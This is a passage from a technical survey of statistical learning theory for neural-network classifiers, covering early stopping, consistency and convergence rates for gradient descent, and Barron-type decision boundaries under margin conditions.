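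Classification ignores the size of the outputs, so this alone does not rule out good classification. But Wu and colleagues show that, for a class of these problems with dimension of order $n \ln n$ and a signal that involves few directions, every classifier that fits all the labels has an excess classification risk of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million lowers this bound by a factor of only 1.4, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess risk.

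*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds in a related model. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and a fraction $p$ of the labels is flipped. If the variance of the clouds along the $i$-th direction falls like $i^{-2a}$, gradient descent stopped at the right time has excess classification risk of order $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$, and no classifier has a better order in the worst case. For $a = 1$ and a million examples, that is $10^{-4}$, ignoring constants. For classifiers that fit every label, the lower bound in dimension $n \ln n$ is of order $1/\ln n$, which is about 0.07 for a million examples, again ignoring constants.

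They prove that for linear classifiers in this model the excess classification risk is at most proportional to the excess logistic risk, even though the flipped labels do not follow a logistic model. Their rate therefore avoids the square root that usually appears when converting a bound on excess logistic risk into one on excess classification risk.

Both analyses choose the stopping time with knowledge of the true weights. Buna and colleagues, for example, stop when $w$ becomes four times as long as the ideal vector. Ji and colleagues' schedule depends only on $n$, but it is too crude to give good rates. In practice one would watch the loss on held-out data, but this loss combines two errors. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates the logistic loss into calibration error, which comes from miscalibrated probabilities and can be corrected after training, and refinement error, which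 comes from failing to tell the classes apart. In its experiments the two errors reached their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither. Stopping at the lowest refinement error and recalibrating afterwards gave a smaller test loss.

Under some conditions, the test error of interpolating linear classifiers approaches the noise rate. Earlier results on when this happens covered rather specialised distributions, and *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) extends them. The lower bounds above also concern particular distributions, so they do not show that fitting every label is always worse.

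In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found that large deep networks may not need early stopping. They trained on 5,600 images of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 images of cars with random labels, then tested on new cats and dogs. In shallow networks and models with fixed features, the test error eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. In large convolutional and residual networks, the test error was lowest after the network had fitted every random label. The same happened when the random labels were given to cats and dogs instead of cars.

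They also found a solvable case with a fixed kernel, which is the setting of the linearised network. A fraction $q$ of the labels is random, the rest follow a linear rule, and $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. On the training inputs the kernel then acts like a linear part plus a multiple $b$ of the identity matrix. The extra part gives the model room to fit random labels, but has almost no effect at new inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to the old ones. A model trained until it fits every label therefore predicts on new inputs as a linear model with penalty $b$ would, so the kernel has regularisation built in. From their formulas for the test error, the best value is

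$$b = \frac{1 - a^2}{a^2}, \qquad a = (1 - q)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is about 1.45. At exactly this value, training to the end beats every earlier stopping time and every other kernel in the family. With a smaller $b$, early stopping helps. With a larger $b$, continued training still helps, but the final model is over-regularised. The error does not tend to the Bayes risk in any of these cases, because $n/d$ stays fixed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network would reach such a favourable balance by training.

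### Beyond the linearised regime

The main limitation of Ji and colleagues' theorem is that it covers only the phase of training in which the network behaves like its linearisation. The sine function of 25 inputs in the previous section shows how much width this can require. Since the benchmark $F$ is itself an infinite-width linearised network, the theorem cannot show any advantage over methods with fixed features. Ji and colleagues list as an open problem whether a similar theorem could hold for training that moves the features, stops before it fits the noise, and outperforms fixed features in some generality.

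Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe in detail what such training may look like. They train both the inner and outer weights of networks with one hidden layer, using a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters. The target outputs depend on a single hidden direction of a Gaussian input, plus noise.

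If the outer weights start small, the network finds the hidden direction within a time that does not depend on the width $m$, while training and test error stay almost equal. The training error then falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant until a time of order $m$, after which the network begins to fit the noise. The test error then rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features, because the network loses the direction it had learned.

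Early stopping still matters in this account, but wider networks leave a longer period in which to stop, and by then they have learned features that a linearised network cannot represent efficiently. The analysis uses a method from statistical physics that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions of the same mean and covariance, and only part of it is rigorously proved. It also uses squared loss and one family of distributions, so it is not a consistency theorem.

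## Other consistency and rate results for gradient descent

Ji and colleagues' consistency theorem needs enormous networks because it covers every distribution with bounded inputs. A network of ordinary size is enough under an assumption about the target's Fourier transform. Braun, Kohler and colleagues (2021) obtained Barron's rate with about $\sqrt n$ hidden units in *The Smoking Gun*, later renamed *Convergence rates for shallow neural networks learned by gradient descent*.

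### Barron's rate with random inner weights

Braun and colleagues estimate the mean $f(x)$ of $Y$ given the input $x$, which is $\eta$ if the labels are 0 and 1. The inputs lie in the unit cube, $f$ is bounded and integrable, and its Fourier transform satisfies

$$|\hat f(\omega)| \le \frac{c}{|\omega|^{d+1}(\ln|\omega|)^2} \quad \text{for } |\omega| \ge 2.$$

The network has $m \approx \sqrt n$ logistic units. Each inner weight vector starts at a random point on a sphere of radius $B = (\ln n)^2 m n^2/\sqrt d$, the offsets are uniform between $-B\sqrt d$ and $B\sqrt d$, and the outer weights start at or near zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty of order $\frac1m\sum_k c_k^2$ on the outer weights. After about $n^{1.75}$ steps of size about $n^{-1.25}$, both up to logarithmic factors, the clipped network has expected squared error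 of order $(\ln n)^4/\sqrt n$. By the plug-in inequality, the excess classification risk is of order $n^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the same exponent as for empirical risk minimisation.

The proof bounds the approximation error using Barron's formula, which after rescaling writes $f$ as an integral of threshold units $\mathbf 1[\omega \cdot x/|\omega| \ge t]$ with weights of size $|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,|\sin(|\omega|t + \theta)|$. The algorithm cannot sample units in proportion to these weights because $f$ is unknown, so the proof uses rejection sampling. It assigns each random unit an imaginary frequency length, drawn from a density that falls like $1/(|\omega|^d(\ln|\omega|)^2)$, and keeps the unit with probability proportional to the ratio of the target density to this one. The decay condition bounds the ratio, so a fixed fraction of the units is kept. A threshold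 unit depends only on its direction and $t$, so the network does not use the imaginary length. The kept units get outer weights of equal size, the rest get zero, and the sampling lemma bounds the error.

The proof allots $(\ln n)^4$ random units to each unit to be kept, so that one draw of the weights is enough. If all constants equal 1, the width $\sqrt n$ exceeds $(\ln n)^4$ only beyond about 300 billion examples.

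The inner weights hardly need training. At $n = 1{,}000$ with ten inputs, $B$ is about $5 \times 10^8$, so the logistic units are nearly threshold units. With high probability no training input comes near the jump of any unit that the approximation uses, so these units receive almost no gradient. The remaining problem is quadratic in the outer weights, and the penalty gives it enough curvature for steady progress. Braun and colleagues call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning. They also show that solving the linear least-squares problem for the outer weights directly gives the same rate. This avoids the gradient steps, whose number at $n = 1{,}000$ rises from about 180,000 to about $10^{12}$ when the logarithmic factors are included (again with constants equal to 1).

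### How much stronger the decay condition is

The decay condition implies a finite Barron constant, since in polar coordinates the part of $C_f$ above frequency 2 is at most a constant times $\int_2^\infty dr/(r(\ln r)^2) = 1/\ln 2$. The converse is false because $\hat f$ could have, for every $k$, a bump of height $4^{-k}$ supported on a set of unit volume near frequency $2^k$. The Barron constant would then be finite, but the bumps would be too tall for the decay condition.

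The decay condition of Braun and colleagues seems much stronger than Barron's, though they describe it as slightly stronger. Barron's condition limits an average, so $f$ may have strong waves in a few directions. The decay condition limits $\hat f$ at every frequency, and in ten dimensions it allows a height of only about $5 \times 10^{-24}\,c$ at frequency 100. By Parseval's formula, it also implies that $f$ has square-integrable derivatives of order $d/2 + 1$. The best possible squared error for functions with $s$ such derivatives is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, which here is $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$, or $n^{-0.545}$ for ten inputs. Classical estimators such as splines reach that rate when the inputs are spread evenly, so on this class a network has no advantage in rate over functions fixed in advance. This also explains why random inner weights are good enough, since the hard cases in Barron's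 lower bound for fixed functions are single cosines, which the decay condition excludes unless they are tiny.

Braun and colleagues state a lower bound of $n^{-1/2-1/(d+1)}$ up to logarithms, but the construction in their proof gives the larger $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$. Ma and Yang prove that least squares over deep ReLU networks attains the latter exponent on the whole of Barron's class, and that no estimator does better. For gradient descent, the theorem of Braun and colleagues covers the whole class only if $f$ is radially symmetric. $|\hat f|$ is then spread evenly over all directions, so a finite Barron constant can replace the decay condition.

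They also weaken the condition by one power of $|\omega|$, to $|\hat f(\omega)| \le c/(|\omega|^d(\ln|\omega|)^2)$, which allows an infinite Barron constant but keeps the total strength $\int|\hat f|$ finite. The units now wrap $\omega \cdot x$ into the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ before applying the sigmoid, so each one is a periodic square wave. A wave of frequency 1,000 then needs no more mass than a wave of frequency 1. Least squares on the outer weights of these units reaches squared error $n^{-1/2}$, which is optimal for this class up to logarithms.

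In simulations with 200 or 400 examples, the least-squares network had the smallest median error in 15 of 24 comparisons with ordinary trained networks of one, three or six hidden layers. On one smooth function of seven inputs, its error was 0.0006 times that of a constant prediction, compared with 0.03 times for the best trained network. With 400 examples of a target that depends on a single direction, $\tanh$ of a weighted sum of six inputs, the best trained network had between a quarter and a half of the least-squares network's error.

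### Universal consistency for a deep network

Drews and Kohler (2024), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, assume nothing about $f$ and require only that $Y$ has a finite mean square. They prove that the expected squared error tends to zero. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they allow unbounded inputs. With labels 0 and 1, the plug-in classifier is therefore weakly universally consistent.

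The network is a weighted sum of $K$ small logistic networks. Each has at least two layers and $r \ge 2d$ units per layer. The first-layer weights start uniformly between $-n^\tau$ and $n^\tau$ with $\tau < 1/(d+1)$, the deeper weights start in a range of order $(\ln n)^2$, and the outer weights start at zero. The only regularisation term is a penalty on the sum of squared outer weights. Gradient descent uses step size $1/\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is at least $K^{3/2}$ times a power of $\ln n$, and stops after about $\Lambda \ln n$ steps. $K$ must grow faster than $n^r \ln n$, but no faster than some power of $n$.

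The approximation step uses only universal approximation, not Barron's theorem. A small network can approximate the indicator of a box. Each of $2d$ units in the first layer detects whether the input is on the inner side of one face, a unit in the next layer fires only if all $2d$ units fire, and any remaining layers pass the result on. Weighted sums of box indicators can approximate any square-integrable function.

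These boxes have to arise by chance from the random start. Suppose $r = 2d$. The first layer then has $2d(d+1)$ weights, and each may miss its ideal value by about $\ln n$. Up to logarithms, a small network succeeds with probability $n^{-2d(d+1)\tau}$, which is larger than $n^{-2d}$ because $\tau(d+1) < 1$. With more than $n^{2d}$ small networks, some succeed almost surely. With a thousand examples and ten inputs, the number $K$ of small networks is above $10^{60}$. Even with one input, there are several million small networks and more than $10^{36}$ steps.

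The huge number of parameters does no statistical harm, because the total training time (step size times number of steps) is only about $\ln n$. This keeps the inner weights near their starting range and the network's derivatives bounded. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the class is then of order $n^{\tau d}$ up to small factors, which is much less than $n$ and does not depend on $K$.

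Later papers from the same school removed the penalty and added rates. *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) proves universal consistency without a regularisation term, and a rate near $n^{-1/(1+d)}$ for suitably smooth $f$. If $f$ is a sum of functions of $d^*$ inputs each, $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the rate. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) comes close to the optimal rate $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ for functions with smoothness $p$. With ten inputs, this rate is $n^{-1/2}$ when $p = 5$, so matching Barron's exponent requires about five derivatives. *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) obtains the same rate when the number of gradient descent steps is chosen from the data. In applications, this number is much smaller than the theoretical one.

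### Infinitely wide and deep networks

All of these methods avoid fitting the training labels exactly. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, found that some networks that do fit them are consistent when first the width and then the depth tends to infinity. In the infinite-width limit, training to the end on squared error becomes a kernel method with the neural tangent kernel. The result assumes that the inputs have a density on the part of the unit sphere where all coordinates are nonnegative.

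The outcome depends on $A = E\varphi(Z)$, $A' = E\varphi'(Z)$ and $B' = E\varphi'(Z)^2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and the activation $\varphi$ is scaled so that $E\varphi(Z)^2 = 1$.

| Condition | Limiting classifier | Example | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A \ne 0$ | majority label of the whole sample (in every case worked out so far) | ReLU | no |
| $A = A' = 0$ | label of the nearest example | $(x^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$ | no |
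| $A = 0$, $A' \ne 0$ | vote with weights of order $\lvert x - x_i\rvert^{-\alpha}$ | $(x^3 + (\sqrt6 - 3)x)/\sqrt{12}$ for $d = 2$ | if $\alpha = d$ |

In the toy problem, predicting the majority label everywhere has risk 0.433, which is even worse than copying the label of one earlier example.

The weights in the third row come from applying the same function in every layer. Let $z$ be the inner product of two inputs. For the cubic activation in the table, each layer replaces $z$ by $(z + z^3)/2$. This function has slope 2 near $z = 1$, so the gap $1 - z$ between two close inputs doubles in each layer until it is of moderate size. From then on $z$ is small, and each layer halves it. If one pair has half the squared distance of another, its $z$ starts halving one layer later and ends up twice as large. In the limit the weight is therefore proportional to $1/|x - x_i|^2$. In general $\alpha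 = 2\ln(1/A'^2)/\ln B'$, and for every $d \ge 2$ some cubic polynomial makes $\alpha$ equal to $d$.

The number of examples at distance between $\rho$ and $2\rho$ grows like $n\rho^d$, so if each has weight $\rho^{-d}$, every doubling of the distance contributes the same total weight. The nearest example dominates if the exponent $\alpha$ is larger than $d$, and the distant examples dominate if it is smaller. At $\alpha = d$, there are about $(\log_2 n)/d$ doublings between the nearest example and the far side of the sphere, so the distant examples' share of the weight shrinks only like $1/\ln n$. Halving that share requires squaring the sample size. Partha Mitra and Clément Sire had already found a logarithmic rate for such rules.

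The consistency comes entirely from this kernel argument, which involves no finite network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether networks of finite width and depth that fit every label can be consistent. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) finds that the kernel description breaks down for the losses that practitioners use in classification, and notes that earlier guarantees hold for a fixed, finite training time. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) recovers the kernel description by penalizing the distance from the starting weights, or by using targets that give every class a positive probability.

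### A disputed answer for finite networks

Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, present a theorem that would answer the question. Their classifier minimises the average logistic loss over ReLU networks with width or depth at least $n$, a number of nonzero weights proportional to $n$, and bounded weights. They state that it fits every training label and is strongly universally consistent. They call the classifier computable because the logistic loss is convex, unlike the count of errors. But the loss is convex in the network's output, not in its weights, and they do not analyse how to find the minimum. For the approximation error they combine Lusin's theorem with universal approximation, much as Ji and colleagues do for the log-odds.

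The proof does not seem to hold. It uses only one property of the trained network, that it fits all the labels, as Ko and Huo note in a remark. But suppose the input is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is always $+1$. A ReLU network with about $4n$ units can be positive in a tiny interval around each training input and negative elsewhere, so that it fits every label but is wrong almost everywhere. According to the proof, for large $n$, every network with a given excess risk, whatever its size, makes more training errors than a good network would. This network is a counterexample at every $n$. The error appears to be in a step that extends the map from networks to functions to a larger, compact set. Such an extension exists if the target space is compact, but the target space here, the unit ball of continuous functions, is not.

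Noisy labels at repeated inputs cause a smaller difficulty. In the toy problem, the same input occurs with both labels, so no classifier can fit the whole sample.

A different proof might establish the theorem for a particular choice of minimiser, but it would have to use the way the training rule chooses among the networks that fit the data. The results of Ji and colleagues and of Kornowski and colleagues suggest that the usual choices fail in one dimension. Drews and Kohler cite a similar negative result for regression, by Kohler and Adam Krzyżak, that no estimate that interpolates the data is consistent for general input distributions.

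The proof of the rates in the same paper does not depend on that argument. The rates hold when the inputs have a bounded density and $\eta$ belongs to a class that a known number of bits can describe to a given accuracy and that deep networks approximate equally efficiently. If $\eta$ has $s$ derivatives in the Besov sense, a notion related to the square-integrable derivatives above, the excess risk is of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithms, and no rule does better. With ten input variables and $s = 5$ this is $n^{-1/4}$. But the classifier minimises the number of training errors, which is computationally hard, and the networks it uses are not wide, with only about $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ nonzero weights, or $\sqrt n$ in the example.

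### Training that moves the weights far

In the theorems about gradient descent above, the inner weights stay close to their random start. Dividing the sum over units by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ makes them move further, because each unit then contributes so little that it has to move a distance that does not shrink with the width. As the width grows, the network becomes an average over a probability distribution $\nu$ on the weights, the same object as an infinite-width network in Barron space, and training changes that distribution. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) reviews why this helps. A loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in $\nu$, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, known as mean-field Langevin dynamics, converges to the global minimum of a regularised loss.

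*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) derives statistical rates from this for Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on $M$ hidden directions. The regularised loss is the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the negative entropy of $\nu$, where the temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The entropy term favours spread-out weights, but at low temperature the trained distribution concentrates around the hidden directions, with a sharp change near $\lambda = 1$. The squared error is of order $Md/n$ up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal. For $d = 100$, $M = 5$ and a million examples, $Md/n$ is 0.0005.

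This rate is much faster than Barron's $n^{-1/2}$, but it holds for a much smaller class. The theorem assumes that the activation suits the target's dependence on each direction, so approximation error is not an issue and the proof uses neither Barron's theorem nor universal approximation. The result describes an infinitely wide network at the end of training and gives no rate for a network of finite width.

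*Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) studies a variant of Braun and colleagues' least-squares method in which the inner weights can also move, for targets that a network can represent exactly. The method refits the outer weights by linear regression at each moment while the inner weights move slowly. The distribution of the inner weights then follows a type of diffusion equation.

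For networks of fixed width, Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study how much data gradient descent needs to find the hidden directions. They derive a threshold for $n/d$, as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, that depends on the target, the loss, the activation, the width and the starting weights. Training first learns the directions in which the gradient of the loss is large. Once the gradient is small, training moves along directions in which the loss curves downwards, which can reveal further hidden directions.

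Without regularisation, moving the weights does not guarantee a good rate. Gradient descent with a large step size can settle only at minima where the loss is fairly flat. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) examines these solutions for inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball. Flatness limits a weighted version of the mass, in which a unit whose boundary lies at distance $t$ from the centre has weight $(1 - t)^{d+2}$. When $d = 10$, a unit that is active only beyond $t = 0.9$ has weight $10^{-12}$. A flat solution can therefore contain very many such units, each active on very few examples. The gap between training loss and risk still tends to zero, but at a rate that deteriorates exponentially with $d$, and a lower bound shows that this slow rate is a property of the flat solutions themselves. Networks with a small unweighted mass do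 not have this problem.

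## Classifiers whose decision boundary has a finite Barron constant

Most of the rates above that use Barron's condition require $\eta$ to satisfy it. This weakens the bounds for problems with clean labels, even when the boundary between the classes is simple. Caragea and colleagues put the condition on the boundary instead and let $\eta$ jump across it.

### Boundaries made of Barron functions

Let $\Omega$ be the set of inputs with label $+1$. Caragea and colleagues assume that $K$ non-overlapping boxes with sides parallel to the axes cover $\Omega$. Inside each box, $\Omega$ is the part on one side of a graph $x_i = f(x')$, where $x_i$ is one coordinate and $x'$ stands for the other $d - 1$. They also assume that, for every $m$, some ReLU network with $m$ hidden units and bounded weights comes within $B\sqrt{d-1}/\sqrt m$ of $f$ at every point. Any function with Barron constant $C$ satisfies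 this, with $B$ equal to a fixed multiple of $C$.

For $d = 2$, the rectangles must cut the region's outline into pieces that are each the graph of a function of $x_1$ or $x_2$. A disc of radius 1 centred at the origin needs four rectangles. The top and bottom pieces are $x_2 = \pm\sqrt{1 - x_1^2}$ with $|x_1| \le 0.8$, and the side pieces are $x_1 = \pm\sqrt{1 - x_2^2}$ with $|x_2| \le 0.6$. All four functions are smooth on their rectangles, whereas a single function of $x_1$ for the whole upper half of the circle would become vertical at $x_1 = \pm 1$.

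The decision boundary can also have a sharp cusp. For example, the boundary of the region above $x_2 = \sqrt{|x_1|}$ is infinitely steep at the origin. But if we cut the region along the vertical axis, we can write the curved boundary of each half as a smooth function of $x_2$, with $x_1 = x_2^2$ on the right and $x_1 = -x_2^2$ on the left.

The input distribution $\mu$ must not concentrate too much probability near a surface. Caragea and colleagues call $\mu$ tube compatible with exponent $\beta \le 1$ if an input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the graph of any given function, measured along the height axis, with probability at most $c\,\varepsilon^\beta$. The uniform distribution on the unit cube satisfies this with $c = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and any distribution with a bounded density on the cube satisfies it with $\beta = 1$.

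### Approximating the classifier

For every $m$ there is a ReLU network with three hidden layers and at most $7K(m + d)$ units that equals 1 on $\Omega$ and 0 elsewhere, except on a set of inputs of probability at most

$$6\,c\,K B^\beta d^{3/2}\, m^{-\beta/2}.$$

The same network works for every $\mu$ with the given $c$ and $\beta$. The proof has three steps.

1. **Approximate the boundary.** In each box, a network $g$ with one hidden layer of $m$ units stays within $\delta = B\sqrt{d-1}/\sqrt m$ of $f$. This step needs the largest error and not the average squared error, because the inputs may be concentrated where $g$ is least accurate. Barron had stated such a uniform bound for general sigmoidal units in 1992, but Caragea and colleagues could not verify one step of his argument and supply a new proof for ReLU units.
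2. **Threshold it.** The rule $x_i \le g(x')$ gives a different answer from $x_i \le f(x')$ only within $\delta$ of the true boundary, which has probability at most $c\,\delta^\beta$. A ReLU network cannot jump, so two units in the next layer form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance $\delta$. The ramp adds another error of at most $c\,\delta^\beta$.
3. **Glue the pieces together.** For each coordinate, a function $t_j$ equals 1 well inside the box, 0 outside it, and falls linearly over a distance $\delta$ near the faces. If $y$ is the output of step 2, the third layer computes $\max(0,\, t_1 + \dots + t_d + y - d)$. This equals $y$ if every $t_j$ is 1, and 0 if any $t_j$ is 0. Errors occur only near the $2d$ faces, with total probability at most $2d\,c\,\delta^\beta$.

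Adding the errors gives $2(d+1)\,c\,\delta^\beta$ per box, and the theorem rounds this up. For ten uniformly distributed inputs, one box and $B = 1$, the sum is $132/\sqrt m$, and gluing accounts for $120/\sqrt m$ of it. If the single box contains all the inputs, gluing is unnecessary, and the bound falls to 0.1 with 14,400 units in the first layer instead of 1.7 million.

In this theorem, the factor $d^{3/2}$ depends on the dimension, but the exponent of $m$ does not. The constant $B$ and the number of boxes can also depend on $d$, and $B$, like Barron's constant, may be exponentially large in $d$.

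The exponent is nearly the best possible. Caragea and colleagues show that for uniform inputs, networks with $W$ nonzero weights cannot achieve an error of order $W^{-\gamma}$ for any $\gamma > 1/2 + 1/(d-1)$, if the depth is bounded and the weights grow no faster than a power of $W$. For ten inputs this limit is 0.61, and they prove that 0.5 is achievable. Under uniform inputs, the volume where two such regions differ equals the average distance between their boundary functions. A small collection of networks that approximated every region well would therefore also approximate every boundary function well, which is impossible because the boundary functions are too varied.

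Tube compatibility cannot be dropped. Suppose $d = 2$ and the inputs are a finite number of points on the line $x_2 = 0$. A boundary that runs along this line with a tiny bump up or down at each point can label the points in any way, and shrinking the bumps makes its Barron constant arbitrarily small. The class of regions therefore has infinite VC dimension, whereas networks of a fixed size have a finite one. So for every network size, there are a distribution and a region for which every network of that size has an error of at least $1/16$. Barron's theorem for functions holds for every $\mu$ because such tiny bumps hardly change the squared error, but in classification each bump determines the label of a point.

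### Learning from noise-free labels

Caragea and colleagues assume that every training label is correct, so $\eta$ is 1 on $\Omega$ and 0 elsewhere. The Bayes risk is therefore zero, and a classifier's excess risk equals its risk.

Their learning rule picks the network with the fewest training errors among networks with the architecture above. With uniform inputs and a width of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, its risk is of order

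$$\sqrt{Bc}\; K\, d^{5/4} \Big(\frac{\ln n}{n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

This bound has the same power of $n$ as the plug-in bound for an $\eta$ with a finite Barron constant. For ten-dimensional inputs, with $B$, $c$, $K$ and the leading constant set to 1, it falls to 0.1 only at about 26 billion examples. Caragea and colleagues also show that, for even $d$, no learning rule can have an exponent above $\frac12(d+2)/(d-1)$, a limit that tends to $1/2$ as $d$ grows. Their argument assumes the learner knows the exact height of the boundary at $n$ points, although a label shows only whether the boundary is above or below an input. They conjectured that neither bound was optimal.

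Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, found the optimal exponent for how fast the error falls with sample size when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The exponent is about 0.38 for $d = 10$ inputs and tends to $1/3$ as $d$ grows. Minimising the hinge loss over deep networks nearly achieves it. In high dimensions, cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times as much data, instead of the ten thousand times required by an exponent of $1/4$.

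The rate improves because the proof uses the absence of noise. A classifier with risk $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ noise-free examples with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Networks with $m$ units can label the sample in roughly $e^{m \ln n}$ ways, so probably none that fits the sample has a risk much above $m/n$, ignoring logarithms and factors of $d$. The general bound used by Caragea and colleagues gives only $\sqrt{m/n}$. Balancing $m/n$ against the approximation error $1/\sqrt m$ gives $m = n^{2/3}$ and a risk of $n^{-1/3}$. This argument is heuristic because even the best network makes a few errors, but it gives the correct exponent.

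### Few inputs near the boundary

Inputs close to the boundary are the hard ones, and some data sets have few of them. The geometric margin condition requires

$$\mu\{x : \text{distance from } x \text{ to the boundary} \le \varepsilon\} \le c\,\varepsilon^\gamma.$$

Uniform inputs and a smooth boundary give $\gamma = 1$. A larger $\gamma$ means that the inputs thin out faster towards the boundary, and if a gap separates the classes, the condition holds for every $\gamma$. The margin exponent $\gamma$ describes where the inputs lie, unlike the noise exponent $\alpha$ in the earlier sections, which limits how often $\eta$ is close to $1/2$ and the labels are nearly random.

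García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, combine this condition with tube compatibility and noise-free labels. The boundary network is still off by about $1/\sqrt m$, but a strip of that width now has probability of only about $m^{-\gamma/2}$. Balancing this against $m/n$ gives

$$m = n^{2/(2+\gamma)}, \qquad \text{risk of order } n^{-\gamma/(2+\gamma)} \text{ up to a logarithm}.$$

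The rule minimises the hinge loss, which suits a target that jumps because its expected value is smallest at the Bayes classifier itself.

The approximation bound depends on the dimension through $Kd\,\big((d-1)B^2/m\big)^{\gamma/2}$. A large $\gamma$ therefore helps only once $m$ exceeds $(d-1)B^2$, which is 783 units for images with 784 pixels and $B = 1$. The weights can also grow like $(m/B)^{\gamma/\beta}$. The margin condition does not make inputs near the faces of the boxes rare, so the ramps there have to be much steeper.

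García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, prove that for $\gamma \ge 1$ no learning rule can achieve a rate with an exponent above $\gamma/\big(\gamma + 2(d-1)/(d+1)\big)$. In the proof, they divide the boundary into many small cells and add a slight bump to some of them. A learning rule can detect a bump only from examples that fall inside it, and a strong margin makes such examples rare. Mistakes there also add less to the risk, so the bound on the exponent still increases with $\gamma$.

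The table gives the exponents of $n$ for ten inputs. The last column is for boundaries that are only Lipschitz, where the exponent is $\gamma/(\gamma + d - 1)$.

| Margin exponent $\gamma$ | Achieved, Barron boundary | Upper limit, Barron boundary | Lipschitz boundary | $n^{2/(2+\gamma)}$ for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1,000 |
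| 5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 10 |

A strong margin helps with any boundary, and the Barron condition matters most when the margin is weak.

García and Petersen tested the 2024 rates on points in 3 and 50 dimensions with a spherical boundary, and on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They randomly removed examples near the boundary to imitate values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 5. On the synthetic data, increasing the sample size 250-fold cut the test loss by a factor of just over 100 for the strongest margins and about 10 for weaker ones. This agrees with the theory, but the test is favourable to it. For the images, they kept only examples that a first network had classified correctly, and used that network's output in place of the distance to the boundary. They also trained with a gradient method, whereas the theorem concerns the exact minimiser.

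### Adding label noise

García and Petersen exclude noise because it can hide the effect of the boundary. Petersen and Voigtlaender illustrate this with regression. If a function of ten inputs has 20 derivatives, the best possible error is of order $n^{-0.4}$ from $n$ noisy values and $n^{-2}$ from $n$ exact values.

Kim, Ohn and Kim (2021), whose theorem García and Petersen compare with their own, allow both noise and inputs near the boundary. For a Lipschitz boundary, noise exponent $\alpha$ and margin exponent $\gamma$, networks that minimise the hinge loss have excess risk of order $n^{-r}$, up to logarithms, with

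$$r = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + 2 + (d-1)(\alpha+1)/\gamma}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 10$, $r$ is 0.10 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.42 at $\gamma = 10$. It tends to $2/3$ as $\gamma \to \infty$, so in this bound noise limits the rate however few inputs lie near the boundary. The rate depends heavily on $d$ unless $\gamma$ is of order $d$.

The earlier rate of Ko and colleagues for the logistic loss allows noise, and its exponent does not depend on $d$. They assume that $\eta$ locally belongs to the class of functions that Caragea and colleagues use for boundaries. They also assume the noise condition, but not a geometric margin.

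### A smooth $\eta$ or a smooth boundary

Two distributions on the unit square show how different the assumptions are. In the first, the inputs are uniform and

$$\eta(x) = \tfrac12 + 0.1 \cos(20\pi x_1)\cos(20\pi x_2).$$

The Barron constant of $\eta$ is about 8.9, but the Bayes classifier is a chessboard with 441 cells. Each box can overlap only one $+1$ cell, so the boundary condition requires 221 boxes. With ten inputs and the same pattern in every coordinate, the Barron constant is about 20, but the number of boxes exceeds 8 trillion.

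In the second distribution, the label is $+1$ exactly when $x_2 \le \frac12 + 0.1\sin(2\pi x_1)$. One box is enough, and the boundary function has Barron constant 0.63. But the Barron constant of $\eta$ is infinite, because $\eta$ jumps from 1 to 0 across the curve.

| Distribution | Bayes risk | Barron constant of $\eta$ | Boxes | Assumption that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth $\eta$, chessboard boundary | 0.46 | 8.9 | 221 | Barron's condition on $\eta$ |
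| Jump across a wavy line | 0 | infinite | 1 | Barron-type boundary, noise-free labels |
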